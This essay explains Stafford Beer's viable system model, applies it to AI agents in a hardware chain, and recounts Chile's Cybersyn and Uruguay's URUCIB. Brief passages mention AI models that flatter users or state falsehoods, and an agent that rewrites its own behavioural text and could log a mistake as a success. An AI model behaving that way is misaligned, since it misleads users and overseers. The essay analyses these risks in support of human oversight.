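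A general order takes little effort to send to every shop, but it contains too little variety to replace the shops' judgment. Beer's example is a policy to cut all stocks by 10 per cent, which would make the chain cut its stock of boiler valves by the same proportion as the paint nobody wants. Beer, a former production controller in a steelworks, wrote that managers who ask for a simple control system that cannot go wrong get controls that "cannot go right".

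Giving head office a more detailed picture also doesn't help if its responses stay the same. Beer made this point to Ashby with an example from psychiatry. Mental illnesses had a vast number of names, but only a handful of treatments were then available, so a patient would get one of those few however finely a doctor described the illness. Similarly, a screen that tracks 5,000 products adds little regulation if the manager watching it can only order a general cut.

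The units must therefore settle most matters themselves. In *Brain of the Firm*, Beer wrote that people cannot organize things "down to the last iota" and should not want to. He thought a good manager tries to make regulation easier without imposing it.

But without any limits, the six shops would soon stop working as a chain. They could promise the same grit twice, or spend money another shop needed for wages. Thomas (2006), in *Is the Viable System Model of organization inimical to the concept of human freedom?*, quotes Beer's rule that the higher functions should intervene only as much as they must to hold the whole together. For the chain, this might mean a budget for each shop, a shared stock list and a ban on products that fail safety tests. Within those limits, each manager would run her shop as she liked.

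When one company buys another, it usually promises to respect the new subsidiary's independence. Beer called this promise "poppycock" because belonging to a larger company always takes away some freedom. He also warned that a subsidiary left with all its freedom might try to take over its parent company.

AI agents weaken part of the argument for autonomy. A head office with enough agents could process all 600 of the shops' daily decisions, which no manager of Beer's time could have done. But the agents would still need knowledge held in the shops, much of which is never recorded. Moving the agents from the shops to head office would also not make their decisions any easier for the directors to check. Centralizing the work would remove the local managers, who are the most likely to notice a wrong decision.

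### Systems inside systems

Recursion is Beer's principle that every viable system contains, and is contained in, systems with the same five functions. Each shop in the chain has its own operations, such as the trade counter, the paint desk and key cutting. A staff rota coordinates them, and the shop's manager divides up the budget, checks the shelves, listens to customers and decides what kind of shop to run. The chain in turn belongs to a local economy and a retail trade, and an observer could describe each of these in the same way.

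This arrangement spreads the work of oversight. If the shops settle 95% of their 600 daily decisions, 30 reach head office. If head office settles 90% of those, three reach the directors. Nobody has to understand everything. The directors, for example, need to know whether their shops are well run, but they can leave the details of valves to the shop managers.

Each level also filters what it reports upward, so it can hide a serious problem as easily as a trivial one. A shop that wrongly believes it has dealt with a problem will not report it. System 3* and the algedonic signal give the higher levels two other ways to learn of such problems, although they share the weaknesses of other audits and filters.

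### Two ways to use agents

An organization can limit agents to the work of System 1, or it can also let them scan for opportunities and propose projects, which is much of System 4's work. The table compares these arrangements for the hardware chain.

| Function | Agents only carry out operations | Agents also scan and propose projects |
|---|---|---|
| Operations (System 1) | Agents set prices, order stock and write to suppliers | Agents do the same work and carry out approved projects |
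| Coordination (System 2) | Shared software stops agents from promising the same stock | The software also has to stop projects from clashing |
| The present (System 3) | People set budgets and targets | People also decide which projects get money and staff |
| Direct checks (System 3*) | People sample the agents' work | People also check the evidence behind proposals |
| Outside and future (System 4) | People look for opportunities | Agents do most of the looking |
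| Identity and policy (System 5) | People decide what the chain is for | People decide, but mostly from what agents tell them |

When agents only carry out operations, people keep every function that sets a direction, but they may stop performing some of them. Beer observed that senior managers have usually been promoted from System 3 and feel uncomfortable with no clear duties "beyond being wise and pleasant". When something goes wrong below, they take on the kind of problem they understand and never return to their own role. If nobody is performing System 4 either, the organization can only react. Beer compared it to a cat whose higher brain no longer works but which still kicks when prodded. A director who spends her days answering approval prompts is in much the same position. She may catch some bad emails, but nobody is considering whether plumbers will still buy boiler valves in five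 years.

When agents also propose projects, people formally keep Systems 3, 3* and 5, but the balance between Systems 3 and 4 changes. Beer held that System 3, which manages the present, and System 4, which plans for the future, should have equal variety. In most companies, more people manage today's business than think about tomorrow's, but agents can reverse this. If ten agents make 60 proposals a day and the operations manager can properly review 12, System 3 has less variety than System 4. The directors then have to settle the disputes she has no time for, so they go back to judging individual cases.

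The chain could restore the balance by limiting its agents to 12 proposals a day, but this would not protect System 5 from a one-sided view of the outside world. At least one person still has to do System 4 work without relying on the agents. Alarms should also bypass the agents, so that a plumber with a flooded kitchen can reach a person without going through the agent that ordered the valve.

### Where the mappings to AI disagree

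Several writers have applied Beer's model to AI, and they disagree about where the viable system begins and ends. In *Viable Systems*, Kellogg finds all five functions inside a single agent, Strix, which Kellogg built. Its operations consist of using software tools. Version-control software coordinates changes to its memory, and spending caps and to-do lists manage its current work. It scans incoming information, and a written set of values serves as System 5. Strix runs every two hours without supervision, decides how to use its time, and can rewrite parts of its memory, including the text that describes how it should behave.

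Fletcher and Khan (2026), in *Pathways to AGI*, apply Beer's model to a much larger system, in which AI models sit inside agents, agents inside platforms, and platforms inside institutions and their regulators. They regard today's leading AI models as strong in System 1 and weak in the higher functions. In their view, an AI model that flatters its users has a weak System 5, and one that confidently states falsehoods has poor communication between Systems 3 and 4. They expect human oversight and institutions to supply part of the missing functions.

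Kant (2025), in *Develop AI Agents for System Engineering in Factorio*, wants agents to learn the functions of Systems 3 and 4 themselves. Kant argues that most tests give an agent a fixed task in unchanging circumstances, so they can't show whether it can balance efficiency now against the ability to adapt later. *Factorio*, a computer game about building automated factories, would let researchers change the goals or disrupt the factory during a test.

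The disagreement matters most for System 5. Kellogg writes an agent's first values and gives it feedback, then encourages it to maintain itself. If a company did the same, its people would influence the agent's purpose without fully controlling it. Under Fletcher and Khan's mapping, no single agent could supply the whole system's purpose, and the company and its regulators would remain responsible for that purpose.

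They also use algedonic signals for different purposes. Fletcher and Khan's examples are incident reports, emergency stops and teams that attack a system to find its weaknesses, all of which can warn people of danger. Kellogg's main example is a file in which Strix records its own successes. The software puts the last seven days of successes into the agent's memory so that it can tell, without hearing from Kellogg, whether it is making progress. This may help an agent stay on course, but it doesn't alert an overseer to danger, and an agent that misjudges its work could record a mistake as a success. Kellogg admits having had trouble getting these signals to work.

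Recursion could reconcile part of the disagreement, because Strix might be a small viable system inside a larger one, with a person performing System 5 at the level above. Whether Strix is viable in Beer's sense is debatable, since Kellogg has to log in every week to keep it running. Beer might not have counted this against it, as he pointed out that people can't survive without air either. The weekly login also gives Kellogg a reliable way to stop the agent, so an overseer might want to keep that requirement.

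These mappings are proposals and don't show that the model improves oversight. Kellogg reports personal experience with two agents and doesn't compare them with similar agents built differently. Fletcher and Khan give new names to known faults, and other names might fit equally well. For example, a model that states falsehoods could also be described as lacking System 3*, because nothing checks its claims against the facts.

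### What surveys have found

Schwaninger and Scheef ran the largest test of the model covered in these studies, surveying managers at an Austrian business congress. They collected 349 questionnaires, of which 261 were usable. The respondents were mostly senior managers, and about 70% of their firms had at least 50 staff.

The managers answered questions about how well developed each function was. They also rated their firm's culture on 11 scales, such as open to closed, modest to arrogant and long-term to short-term, and these ratings served as the measure of viability. The next table gives the estimated link between each function and the culture rating, with the other functions held constant. A positive number means firms where the function was better developed had a healthier culture by this measure.

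| Function | All firms | Firms with under 50 staff |
|---|---|---|
| Operations (System 1) | 0.15 | 0.17 |
| Coordination (System 2) | 0.21 | 0.19 |
| The present (System 3) | −0.06 | −0.19 |
| Outside and future (System 4) | 0.13 | 0.09 |
| Identity and policy (System 5) | 0.24 | 0.30 |

Across all firms, the results supported four of the five functions, but not System 3. Schwaninger and Scheef suggest that modern firms manage the present through teams and networks, which their questions missed. Another possibility is that the questions measured how much central management a firm had, for instance whether head office set goals and received cost reports. Beer wanted only as much central management as the whole needed, and a small firm may easily have too much. The survey also couldn't separate System 3* from System 3 statistically, so it provides no evidence on the value of direct checks.

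A healthy culture is also a doubtful stand-in for survival. The same person rated both the functions and the culture, so someone who liked their employer might have given high marks to everything. Some questions overlap too. "Shared values" counted towards System 2 and a "coherent" culture towards viability, so a link between the two scores is to be expected. The financial measures, which might have provided a more independent test, were inconclusive. The published figures also contain an error, since the breakdown of firms by number of strong functions adds up to 353, not 261.

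More fundamentally, a survey of this kind can't test Beer's claim that the five functions are necessary and sufficient for survival, because every firm in it was still in business. Researchers would have to find that firms missing any one of the functions fail and that firms with all five survive. On average, the firms surveyed at the congress had fewer than one function that scored above 3 out of 5, yet they were still operating.

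Two earlier doctoral studies came closer in some respects. Cristina Crisan Tran surveyed start-ups in 2006 and found that System 4 had a significant positive influence on viability, though her other results were less clear. Bjørn Frost's 2005 study of knowledge-sharing groups of specialists at Siemens found a strong correlation between the functions and how long the groups lasted. Schwaninger and Scheef knew of no published case in which applying the model had failed, but this probably reflects what consultants and researchers publish as much as it reflects the model. *Governance for intelligent organizations* (2018) nevertheless counts both case studies and a large survey as support, and describes the model's knowledge as durable and reliable.

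### Whether the model could be wrong

Critics have objected that any organization that exists is viable by definition, so the model would have nothing to explain. Beer replied that an organization may exist today and still be close to failure, as a maker of buggy whips was when cars arrived. Monopolies and large public services can also survive for years at enormous cost while working badly.

This is a fair answer to the objection about definitions, but it makes the model harder to test. A defender can say that a surviving company without System 4 will fail eventually, and can blame the missing function if it does. Beer accepted that nobody can prove a model and that it must be open to refutation. For a real test, analysts would rate companies' functions now, publish their predictions and count the survivors in ten years.

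The analysts would first have to agree on what they were rating. Espejo (2022) recalls in *Cybersyn, big data, variety engineering and governance* how hard this was for the team that applied the model in Chile. They had to decide whether a finance department could be an autonomous unit and whether quality control in a factory belonged to System 1, 3 or 4, and *Brain of the Firm* did not cover either question. If two analysts can classify the same department differently, each can find all five functions in almost any company.

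The model is more useful as a list of questions. A company can ask who coordinates its agents, who checks their work directly and who studies the market without their help. If the answer to any of these is "nobody", that is worth knowing whether or not Beer's five functions are exactly the right ones. The answers are also specific enough for other people in the company to dispute.

### Who holds the power

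Other critics, several of whom Thomas reviews, accept that the model might work but worry about whose interests it would serve. In 1973, John Adams called it a model of a tyranny because it would work as well for a master and his slave as for a minister and a worker. Peter Checkland disliked the idea that units should have only as much freedom as the system's cohesion allows. Werner Ulrich argued that the model explains how a system stays stable but gives the people in it no help in choosing its goals.

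Beer's defenders answer that he wanted to limit central power. Espejo describes the model as an instrument for balancing power between a government and its companies, and thinks people miss this when they treat the model as an information system. Thomas argues that the critics use "freedom" loosely and overlook what Beer wrote about its different aspects. Beer noted that employees, unlike a liver, can resign from an oppressive system, although resigning is harder for someone who can't find another job.

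The rule of minimum intervention also leaves open how much control cohesion requires. Beer believed that freedom was "in principle a computable function of systemic purpose as perceived", but a company's owners, staff and customers may perceive its purpose differently. In practice, somebody has to decide, and that person will often be the one who gains from more control.

AI agents make this criticism more serious. Managers have always depended on staff who could argue, stall or leave, which gave the staff some power over System 5 even if they had none on the organization chart. A company that replaces them with agents may lose that check. The loss would not show up in Beer's model, which specifies the functions an organization needs but not who should perform them. An agent could perform all five functions, as Kellogg's does. Anyone who thinks people should keep System 5 needs a moral or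 political reason from outside the model.

Much of this argument has been about Beer's work in Chile. Thomas uses ideas from the philosopher Karl Popper to judge whether the Chilean government's leaders were hostile to democracy, and concludes that they were not. This conclusion supports Beer's decision to work for them, but a system of control can outlast the people who commissioned it.

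## Project Cybersyn in Chile, 1971 to 1973

Salvador Allende, Chile's first democratically elected socialist president, took office in November 1970. He wanted to bring the main industries under state ownership while keeping the constitution and civil liberties. By the end of 1971 his government had taken over the major mining companies and 68 other important firms. Workers sometimes seized factories without waiting for the government, and fewer than a quarter of the firms the government took over in that first year had been on its original list.

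The government put a manager called an interventor in charge of each firm. The parties in Allende's coalition split these posts equally, regardless of how many qualified people each party had, and some workers refused to listen to an interventor from a rival party. CORFO, the state development corporation, had to supervise all the interventors, and the variety it faced was growing much faster than its ability to regulate it.

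Fernando Flores, a 28-year-old engineer with the third-highest post at CORFO, had learned about Beer's ideas as a student, while working for a team that Beer's consultancy had sent to Chile. He wrote to Beer in July 1971. Beer arrived on 4 November and explained his viable system model to Allende eight days later. By Beer's account, which his interpreter confirmed, Allende had trained as a pathologist and easily followed the comparison with the human nervous system. Allende asked for a system that would decentralize, involve workers and avoid bureaucracy. He said "At last, the people" when Beer reached System 5, the function Beer had reserved for the president.

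The historian Eden Medina later interviewed many of the participants and studied Beer's papers. The main historical sources on the project are her article *Designing Freedom, Regulating a Nation* (Medina, 2006) and her book *Cybernetic Revolutionaries* (Medina, 2011). The article appeared in Spanish as *Diseñar la libertad, regular una nación* (Medina, 2014).

### The four parts

Beer's team called the system Cybersyn, from "cybernetics" and "synergy". The state computer company, ECOM, owned four mainframes and could offer the team time on only one. But the state telecommunications company had 400 telex machines in storage, which the previous government had bought and never installed. Telex machines send typed messages to each other over a communications line, so the team could use them to link factories all over Chile to a single computer in Santiago.

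| Part | As designed | As built |
|---|---|---|
| Cybernet, the telex network | Carries production figures from every state-run firm | In regular use, though many firms never joined the system |
| Cyberstride, the warning software | Detects changes in production and warns the factory | Running, but its warnings often came late |
| CHECO, the economic model | Lets officials try out policies on a simulated economy | Experimental versions only |
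| The operations room | Lets officials study current data and decide together | A prototype, finished in December 1972 |

Ron Anderton, an English engineer, led most of the work on CHECO, using simulation software developed by Jay Forrester at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. The team tested the model on national statistics and got disappointing results, which Beer and his colleagues blamed on the age of the statistics. Old data may have been part of the problem, but newer data would not have corrected a model that had the relationships in the economy wrong.

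The operations room became the best-known part of Cybersyn because of how it looked. It was hexagonal, with seven fibreglass chairs facing inwards, and each chair had large buttons in the armrest for changing the displays. Beer did not want a keyboard, because he assumed the men in the chairs would not know how to type and would need a secretary. He also thought big buttons would make the room suitable for committees of workers.

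The buttons controlled slide projectors behind the wall, and graphic designers drew the charts by hand, as Medina (2012) explains in a magazine extract from *Cybernetic Revolutionaries*. The screens weren't connected to a computer, so they could show a change in production only after somebody had drawn it and loaded the slide. Allende visited on 30 December 1972, sat in one of the chairs and pressed a button.

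### From a cotton mill to an exception report

Cyberstride was designed to read the figures from the factories and pick out the few that needed attention. Suppose the government has taken over a cotton mill. Engineers visit it, draw a flowchart of how it works and choose about five indicators to monitor. These might include energy use, the stock of raw cotton and the share of workers who turn up, which Beer treated as a measure of social unease.

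The software converted production figures into ratios so that it could treat a cotton mill and a cement works alike. Say the mill makes 80 rolls of cloth a day, could make 100 with its present machines and staff, and could make 125 if the government invested in removing its bottlenecks. Its productivity is 80 ÷ 100 = 80%. Its latency, the ratio of its present capacity to its capacity after investment, is 100 ÷ 125 = 80%. Multiplying the two gives its overall performance, 64%.

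One day the mill makes only 72 rolls, so its productivity falls to 72%. A clerk sends the figure to Santiago by telex, and staff there enter it into the computer. The software then checks whether the drop matters.

The software used a forecasting method that P. J. Harrison and C. F. Stevens published in 1971. The method treats each new reading as evidence for or against several explanations. According to *Project Cybersyn*, an online extract from Medina's book, the software tried to tell whether an unusual reading was the start of a steady trend, the start of an accelerating trend, a lasting jump to a new level, or a brief anomaly. The next table gives a simplified version with invented figures and leaves out the accelerating trend.

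| Explanation | Probability before the reading | Chance of a reading near 72% | Probability after the reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary variation | 90% | 0.1% | 9% |
| One bad day | 6% | 10% | 61% |
| A lasting drop | 2% | 10% | 20% |
| The start of a steady decline | 2% | 5% | 10% |

Each figure in the last column is the product of the two figures before it, divided by the total of all four products (0.99%). After one reading, the software calculates a 91% probability that something unusual has happened. But a bad day and a lasting drop explain the reading equally well, so the software rates a bad day as more likely only because bad days are more common.

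The next day's figure is 72% again. If the mill's normal level is still 80%, the chance of another reading this low is about 1%. Suppose the chance is 30% after a lasting drop and 4% in a steady decline, which would probably have lowered productivity further. The same calculation now puts the probability of a lasting drop at about 85%. The second reading makes it much clearer what kind of change has occurred, but the mill has had another day of reduced production.

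Cyberstride would then issue an exception report. With a hundred firms and five indicators each, it might process 500 figures a day and report only a handful, a large attenuation. The report itself would contain very little information. In notes titled *Project Cybersyn*, the statistician Cosma Shalizi (2022) cites the economist Dan Davies for the view that the software could in effect report only that all was well or that "there's something up at the mill".

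That message would help an official in Santiago responsible for dozens of mills. It would be less useful to the interventor, who could see for himself that half the looms had stopped. He would benefit mainly from warnings of changes too gradual to notice on the factory floor.

### Why the factory was to hear first

Beer wanted the exception report to go first to the interventor alone. The engineers gave each factory a recovery time, and if the interventor solved the problem in that time, nobody above him needed to know. If he didn't, an algedonic signal went to the CORFO committee for his industry. If the committee also failed, the problem passed to CORFO's general management and eventually to its most senior officials. The hardware chain's rule about leaking valves, which alerted the directors after 48 hours, worked much the same way.

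Setting the recovery time is difficult. If the mill needs four days to get a spare part but is allowed only two days to recover, the textile committee will hear about every broken loom. If it is allowed three weeks, the committee may learn of a cotton shortage only after production has stopped. Beer called the choice of these times "designing freedom". He accepted that the alarms limited a factory's independence, but thought it more dangerous for higher management to hear nothing while a factory failed to act.

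In practice, the factory did not hear about abnormal figures before anyone else. Telexes in the project's archive show that when Cyberstride detected one, a member of ECOM's staff alerted the factory, the CORFO telex room and Raúl Espejo, the project's director, at the same time. Isaquino Benadof, who led the Chilean programmers, described an even more centralized procedure to Medina, in which his office sent the results to CORFO without notifying the interventors at all. The two accounts may describe different periods or different kinds of result.

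The telexes show who knew about a problem, but not whether CORFO interfered. Still, the grace period had protected the interventors by keeping their superiors uninformed. Once officials in Santiago knew about a problem on the first day, the factory's independence depended on their willingness to wait before intervening.

This safeguard was easy to lose because it was a rule about whom to telephone or telex, and the equipment did not enforce it. All the figures had to go to the only computer, in the capital, so staff there always saw the results before the factory did. Medina concludes that much of Beer's protection for autonomy depended on social and organizational arrangements, which were weak. Beer warned in 1973 that the tools could become instruments of oppression if a government took them over without changing how it managed. By then the military government of Brazil and the apartheid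 government of South Africa had both invited him to build similar systems.

### Late warnings and reluctant managers

Beer's early reports described the system as a tool for controlling the economy in real time, but firms could send figures only once a day. The team's first computer, an IBM machine, was so busy that processing took more than 48 hours, so they moved the work to a less popular Burroughs machine. Espejo acknowledges that data and reports still arrived a few days late, and recalls that the team called this "almost real time".

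Cybersyn's warnings could arrive too late to be useful. *Beer's ideas*, a page on Graham Berrisford's website, quotes an account of a cement-factory manager who realized that a coal shortage might halt production. He travelled to the mine and solved the problem. Several days later, he received a warning from Cybersyn that he might run short of coal.

The software's warning about the coal was correct, but the manager had already learned of the problem by running his factory. Such experiences gave managers little reason to send their figures promptly, and late figures delayed the next warning even further. Benadof was frustrated at having to keep reminding factories to report daily. Neither he nor Espejo had the authority to make them use the system, and many managers weren't convinced it was worth the effort.

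In May 1973 Allende told Congress that the system included 26.7% of the nationalized firms and that these firms earned half of the sector's income. That was more than a hundred firms, and the team had evidently started with the big ones. But this was the government's own count, and it covered firms that had only partly joined. It also didn't measure how many managers acted on what Cyberstride sent them.

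Workers had little to do with Project Cybersyn. Beer wanted them to help design the models of their factories because he thought nobody knew a plant better than its workers. The engineers had instructions to cooperate with workers' committees, but they often dealt only with managers or treated the workers with condescension. Tomás Kohn, who modelled textile factories, wrote to Beer in April 1973 that he had not met one manager who was really motivated by the central idea. He thought people accepted the project's work only as a way to make traditional management more efficient.

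Mademsa, a factory that made electrical equipment, was an exception. Its interventor, Raimundo Beca, had charts made of the main production figures. He recalled that the charts motivated employees, who used them to argue for bonuses and to promote collective output over individual results. The people who saw these figures could act on them without waiting for a warning from Santiago. But Mademsa stopped work on the system when Beca left.

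### The truck owners' strike

In October 1972 a 40,000-member association of truck owners went on strike to stop the government from creating a state trucking company. They refused to carry food, fuel or raw materials, and some blocked the roads. Shopkeepers, professional associations and bank employees joined them, and the United States government gave the strikers substantial financial support. The strikers hoped to bring the economy to a halt.

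Flores proposed a command centre in the presidential palace that would bring together about 35 people, including Allende, his ministers, and leaders of the coalition parties and the national labour federation. Other centres dealt with transport, industry, energy, banking, agriculture, health and the supply of goods. Telex machines, many already in place for Cybersyn, linked the centres. Flores also set up a secret telephone network with 84 numbers.

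Beer estimated that the telex network carried 2,000 messages a day. In the CORFO telex room, 20 machines ran at once, and Beer called the noise "indescribable". A person who spent a minute on each message would have needed more than 33 hours to read a single day's messages, so the government could use them only by dividing the work among many people.

If a factory was running out of fuel, its interventor could report the shortage, and CORFO staff would pass the message to firms that might be able to help. The staff could also find out which trucks were available and which roads were open. Gustavo Silva, who was in charge of energy at CORFO, said the network let the government coordinate the 200 trucks whose operators remained loyal to it. There was only one such truck for every 200 members of the striking association, so it mattered a great deal where each truck went.

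The telex network succeeded here partly because it was used very differently from Cyberstride, which mostly alerted managers to problems in their own factories. The people who received the telex messages had the authority to send a truck or release fuel. The senders had more information about their own shortages than any statistical program had, and could describe them in words. Managers also had a reason to report shortages, since those who asked for fuel might get it. The network therefore increased the government's effective variety.

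Little of this depended on Beer's other tools. Shalizi finds no sign that the strike effort used Cyberstride, the unfinished operations room or any principle of cybernetics, and thinks telegrams would have worked too. Silva did see one advantage in the telex over the telephone. It left a written record, so officials could go back and see why something had gone wrong. But the secret telephone network was running at the same time, and nobody can say how much each contributed to the result.

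Workers also defended their factories, adapted machines to new tasks and set up networks to distribute goods directly to the public, all without a command centre organizing them. In terms of the law of requisite variety, thousands of people dealing with shortages in their own ways came up with far more responses than 35 people in a palace could have devised.

The strike ended on 2 November after Allende made a political compromise and brought three senior military officers into his cabinet. The network didn't break the strike, but by keeping some goods moving it probably gave him more time and a stronger bargaining position. Afterwards, CORFO officials compiled a daily report on production, transport and trouble spots, which was delivered to the palace by hand. Its figures were a few days old, but the government had previously waited about six months for economic statistics.

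### The dispute over its results

People who disagree about Cybersyn are often judging different parts of it. Medina treats the telex network and the daily reports as real help in governing, and argues that the October strike might have ended Allende's presidency early if it had been managed less skilfully. She also thinks the project's history undermines the idea that designers can fix a system's political values in advance.

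Shalizi agrees that the network was useful during the strike but considers Cyberstride "a complete flop" at catching problems early. He disputes that Cybersyn was a decentralized planning system, because people still had to do the planning, such as finding another supplier when the coal ran short, and one computer did all the calculating. He suspects that a finished Cybersyn would have been an early dashboard, a display that tracks performance figures and flags unusual changes. Dashboards can be useful, but it matters who sees them and what those people are allowed to do.

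Espejo concedes that some criticism of the technology may be fair, including the complaint that the operations room displayed plenty of information but gave people few ways to send out decisions. He believes Cybersyn's great contribution was the viable system model, not the equipment. Defending the project this way makes it hard to fault, because the model could still be valuable even if every machine had failed, but it also means giving up the claim that Cybersyn worked as a control system. The Chilean team never put the whole model into practice, because its plans for similar structures inside individual plants and firms were never realized.

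Jacobin's *The Misadventures of Cybersyn* (2024) is harsher, calling the project "a masterful branding effort" and not a road to socialism. It traces the plan to a 1971 strike at the Yarur textile mill, whose workers wanted the state to take over the factory. According to the article, a small, ambitious faction in the government exploited the confusion to strengthen its position.

Some evidence supports the charge of branding. Beer urged the government to feature Cybersyn in its propaganda, and at his request the folk singer Ángel Parra wrote a song about it called "Litany for a Computer and a Baby About to Be Born". According to a colleague's letter, Flores hoped, as a new minister, to benefit from a certain myth about his scientific qualifications. But a project promoted for political reasons can still be useful, and branding doesn't explain why officials relied on the telex machines in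 an emergency, when a glamorous but useless system would have been in the way.

It is fairer to judge each part of Cybersyn by whether it gave someone information in time to change a decision. The telex network did so repeatedly in October 1972. The daily reports probably did too, because they replaced statistics that were months old, although their delivery to the palace doesn't prove that anyone acted on them. On a small scale, Beca's charts at Mademsa gave employees arguments they could use.

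Cyberstride's best-documented warning, about coal, came too late. Cyberstride may have produced timely warnings that nobody recorded or remembered, but its supporters would have had every reason to publicize a clear success. CHECO produced some models, but Shalizi points out that Medina never mentions a decision-maker consulting them. The operations room impressed visitors, but there is no sign that anyone used it to make an economic decision. Three days before the coup, Allende asked for the room to be moved to the presidential palace. Shalizi thinks he mainly wanted to be closer to the telex network.

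### Whether variety was the problem

Two of Allende's ministers later disagreed about whether Ashby's law explained their government's difficulties. After the coup, the new regime imprisoned Flores and Sergio Bitar, the former minister of mining, on Dawson Island in the far south. Flores gave his fellow prisoners a cybernetic account of what had gone wrong, and Bitar used it in his 1986 history. Bitar argued that the government had disrupted the market's self-regulation, which increased the variety the government had to deal with, without replacing that self-regulation or expanding its own controls fast enough.

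Bitar's account fits the nationalized firms well. Prices and profits had once determined many decisions about what a factory should buy and make, and officials now had to make more of those decisions themselves. But Bitar was explaining events after they happened, and he doesn't show how much more variety the government would have needed.

Flores still considered the law of requisite variety useful but no longer thought it was enough. "My problem was not variety," he told Medina about his time in the cabinet. He said it was "the configuration of reality, persuading other people". As a minister he had rarely had time to analyse a crisis, and whatever he said in public had consequences of its own.

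Cybersyn's indicators tracked materials, energy, output and attendance in factories. They left out most of what was damaging the economy, including inflation, hoarding, the black market, a shortage of foreign credit and falling copper prices. Even without delays, Cyberstride could have shown that a mill was running low on cotton, but it could not have provided the foreign currency to buy more.

The truck owners also differed from a disturbance such as a cold draught because they had their own aims and could change tactics when the government found a way round them. Werner Ulrich's objection about the choice of goals has some force here, because the strikers and the government disagreed about what the economy was for. Members of the team had a similar worry at the time. When Beer sent them a draft of a lecture he was to give in February 1973, Espejo replied by telex that society involved "the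 problem of power" as well as control, and warned that cybernetics might serve repression if it ignored that problem. Beer answered that he could not write his next book in one lecture.

### What the coup left unknown

On 11 September 1973 the armed forces overthrew the government, and Allende died in the presidential palace. That day Espejo and a colleague, G. Toro, left CORFO's headquarters with four packages of project documents, which Toro recalled they risked their lives to do. Officers questioned members of the team and tried to understand the system, then lost interest. One soldier stabbed the slides with a knife, and the military dismantled the operations room.

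These faults appeared before the coup, so it did not cause them. Warnings arrived late, managers neglected to report, and the centre received news that was supposed to reach the factories first. But the team had worked for less than two years, in an economy with widespread shortages, and most nationalized firms had not yet joined. Nobody can tell how many of the faults came from Beer's design and how many from the circumstances. With more computers and a calmer economy, the delays might have shrunk to a few hours.

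The interruption also ended the training courses that would have taught workers to use the system, before anyone could see the results. Cybersyn never became important enough to test whether managers would report honestly. If CORFO had started to allocate money or judge careers by Cyberstride's figures, an interventor might have hidden a problem, or exaggerated one to get more supplies. Shalizi notes that Medina doesn't discuss this possibility, and suggests it may not have occurred to anyone involved.

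It is also impossible to know whether CORFO would have restored the factories' grace period after the emergency, or whether its officials would have got used to seeing every problem on the first day. By 1975 the new government had chosen to privatize most of the nationalized firms, and CORFO no longer needed a system for supervising them.

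## What lasted after Cybersyn, and whether it applies to AI agents

In July 1985 Víctor Ganón, a Uruguayan engineer, wrote to Beer offering him "a second chance in Latin America". Uruguay had just returned to democracy after some twelve years of dictatorship, and its new president, Julio María Sanguinetti, wanted Ganón to bring computers into an office that had none. Beer replied that he had been waiting twelve years for such a letter. The result was URUCIB (from "Uruguay" and "cybernetics"), a system that lasted longer than the government that ordered it.

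### What the president wanted to see

URUCIB was meant to warn the president early when something in the country was going wrong. In a chapter of Cuadernos de Beauchef's *Nostalgia del futuro* (2021), Ganón describes a July 1986 meeting where he, Beer and Sanguinetti discussed which figures to include. Sanguinetti opened a monthly folder from the central bank, mostly about money and finance, and stopped at a page near the end. It listed about a dozen indicators, such as milk deliveries to the national dairy cooperative, bus tickets sold in Montevideo and cement consumption. He explained that he had advisers to study the financial figures, but as a politician he wanted to know how people were feeling.

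The design followed Cybersyn's fairly closely, with a telex network, warning software, a team applying the viable system model and a room where the president could look at the results. But it now had computers at both ends of the telex line, so nobody had to punch the figures into cards. Ganón's *No hay gato* (2021), a book about the project, quotes Juan Grompone, one of the engineers behind the equipment, as saying that people could read faster than a telex transmitted. Each character took 150 milliseconds, so if each of 700 indicators needed a 20-character message, a single line could carry them all in 35 minutes, quick enough for daily figures.

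The team wrote its own warning software, Ciberfiltro, using the same forecasting method as Cyberstride. It could also remove patterns that might cause false alarms, such as the seasonal rise and fall in milk deliveries, before checking for real changes. By September 1988 the system held more than 700 indicators and over 1,000 others calculated from them, on a desktop computer with one megabyte of memory. Unusual readings appeared in a menu of news items, each with a graph and a note on where the figures came from.

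In late 1987 Beer predicted that the project would take many years. The team delivered it to Sanguinetti on 3 October 1988.

### URUCIB under later governments

An opposition candidate, Luis Alberto Lacalle, became president in March 1990. Ganón showed him URUCIB a month later and recalls that Lacalle was delighted to inherit it. Accounts differ on what happened next. Ganón writes in his chapter that Lacalle used the system throughout his term, which ended in 1995. *Hidden Histories of Technology and Cybernetics in Latin America*, an UMBAU essay by the researcher José-Carlos Mariátegui, says that it was gradually dismantled after the change of government because priorities had changed.

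Ganón gives dates and names for the first months, and the presidency helped publish a book about the system in early 1992, so the new government evidently didn't drop it immediately. But Ganón had handed the project to his sister Elena in July 1990, so he is a weaker witness for the later years. Both accounts could be partly true if the software stayed in the president's office while the work around it shrank.

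The evidence from other users is more definite. Uruguay's social security bank paid $15,000 for a copy of the software in August 1990 and used it until at least 1995. The province of Buenos Aires and the Argentine presidency signed agreements to use it. Nicaragua's presidency installed it in 1991 under Violeta Chamorro and, according to Ganón, was still using it in 2005, eight years after she left office.

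Ganón had hoped that most of the public bodies that sent figures to URUCIB would also adopt it. He found that their boards and the staff who produced the figures generally liked the idea, but that senior and middle managers resisted. The central bank took seven months to turn him down. Its managers later told him that the system had cost too much and that they didn't think it was useful to the people above them, which meant that they were deciding what their board needed to see.

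Ganón saw these managers as bureaucrats protecting their power. They may also have been right that a board had little use for such a system. Either way, middle managers normally choose and summarize what reaches the top, and a system that sends warnings directly to the board takes away some of that discretion.

### What Espejo thought was missing

Espejo, who had directed Cybersyn, was impressed by Sanguinetti's support and thought URUCIB had influenced national decisions. But he found nothing in Ganón's book about how the viable system model had changed the way Uruguay governed itself. He thought the project had reduced the model to an information system and might have helped create "a more efficient but not necessarily a more effective society", and he was surprised that Beer hadn't insisted on more.

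Espejo reports that Ganón thought emphasizing the balance of variety between government and companies could have turned the model into an ideology. Espejo replied that managers always use some strategy to handle variety, often a coercive one, and that studying these strategies isn't ideological. He conceded that choosing one reveals a person's ideology.

Ganón's own account suggests a more practical defence. Beer wanted the indicators to come only from the model and from flowcharts of how each organization worked, as in Chile. Ganón's team thought this would leave out markets and customers, and the president had asked for other figures. The team did what its client wanted. In late 1987 Beer asked to be described in future as a consultant instead of a co-director, since he had no control over the project.

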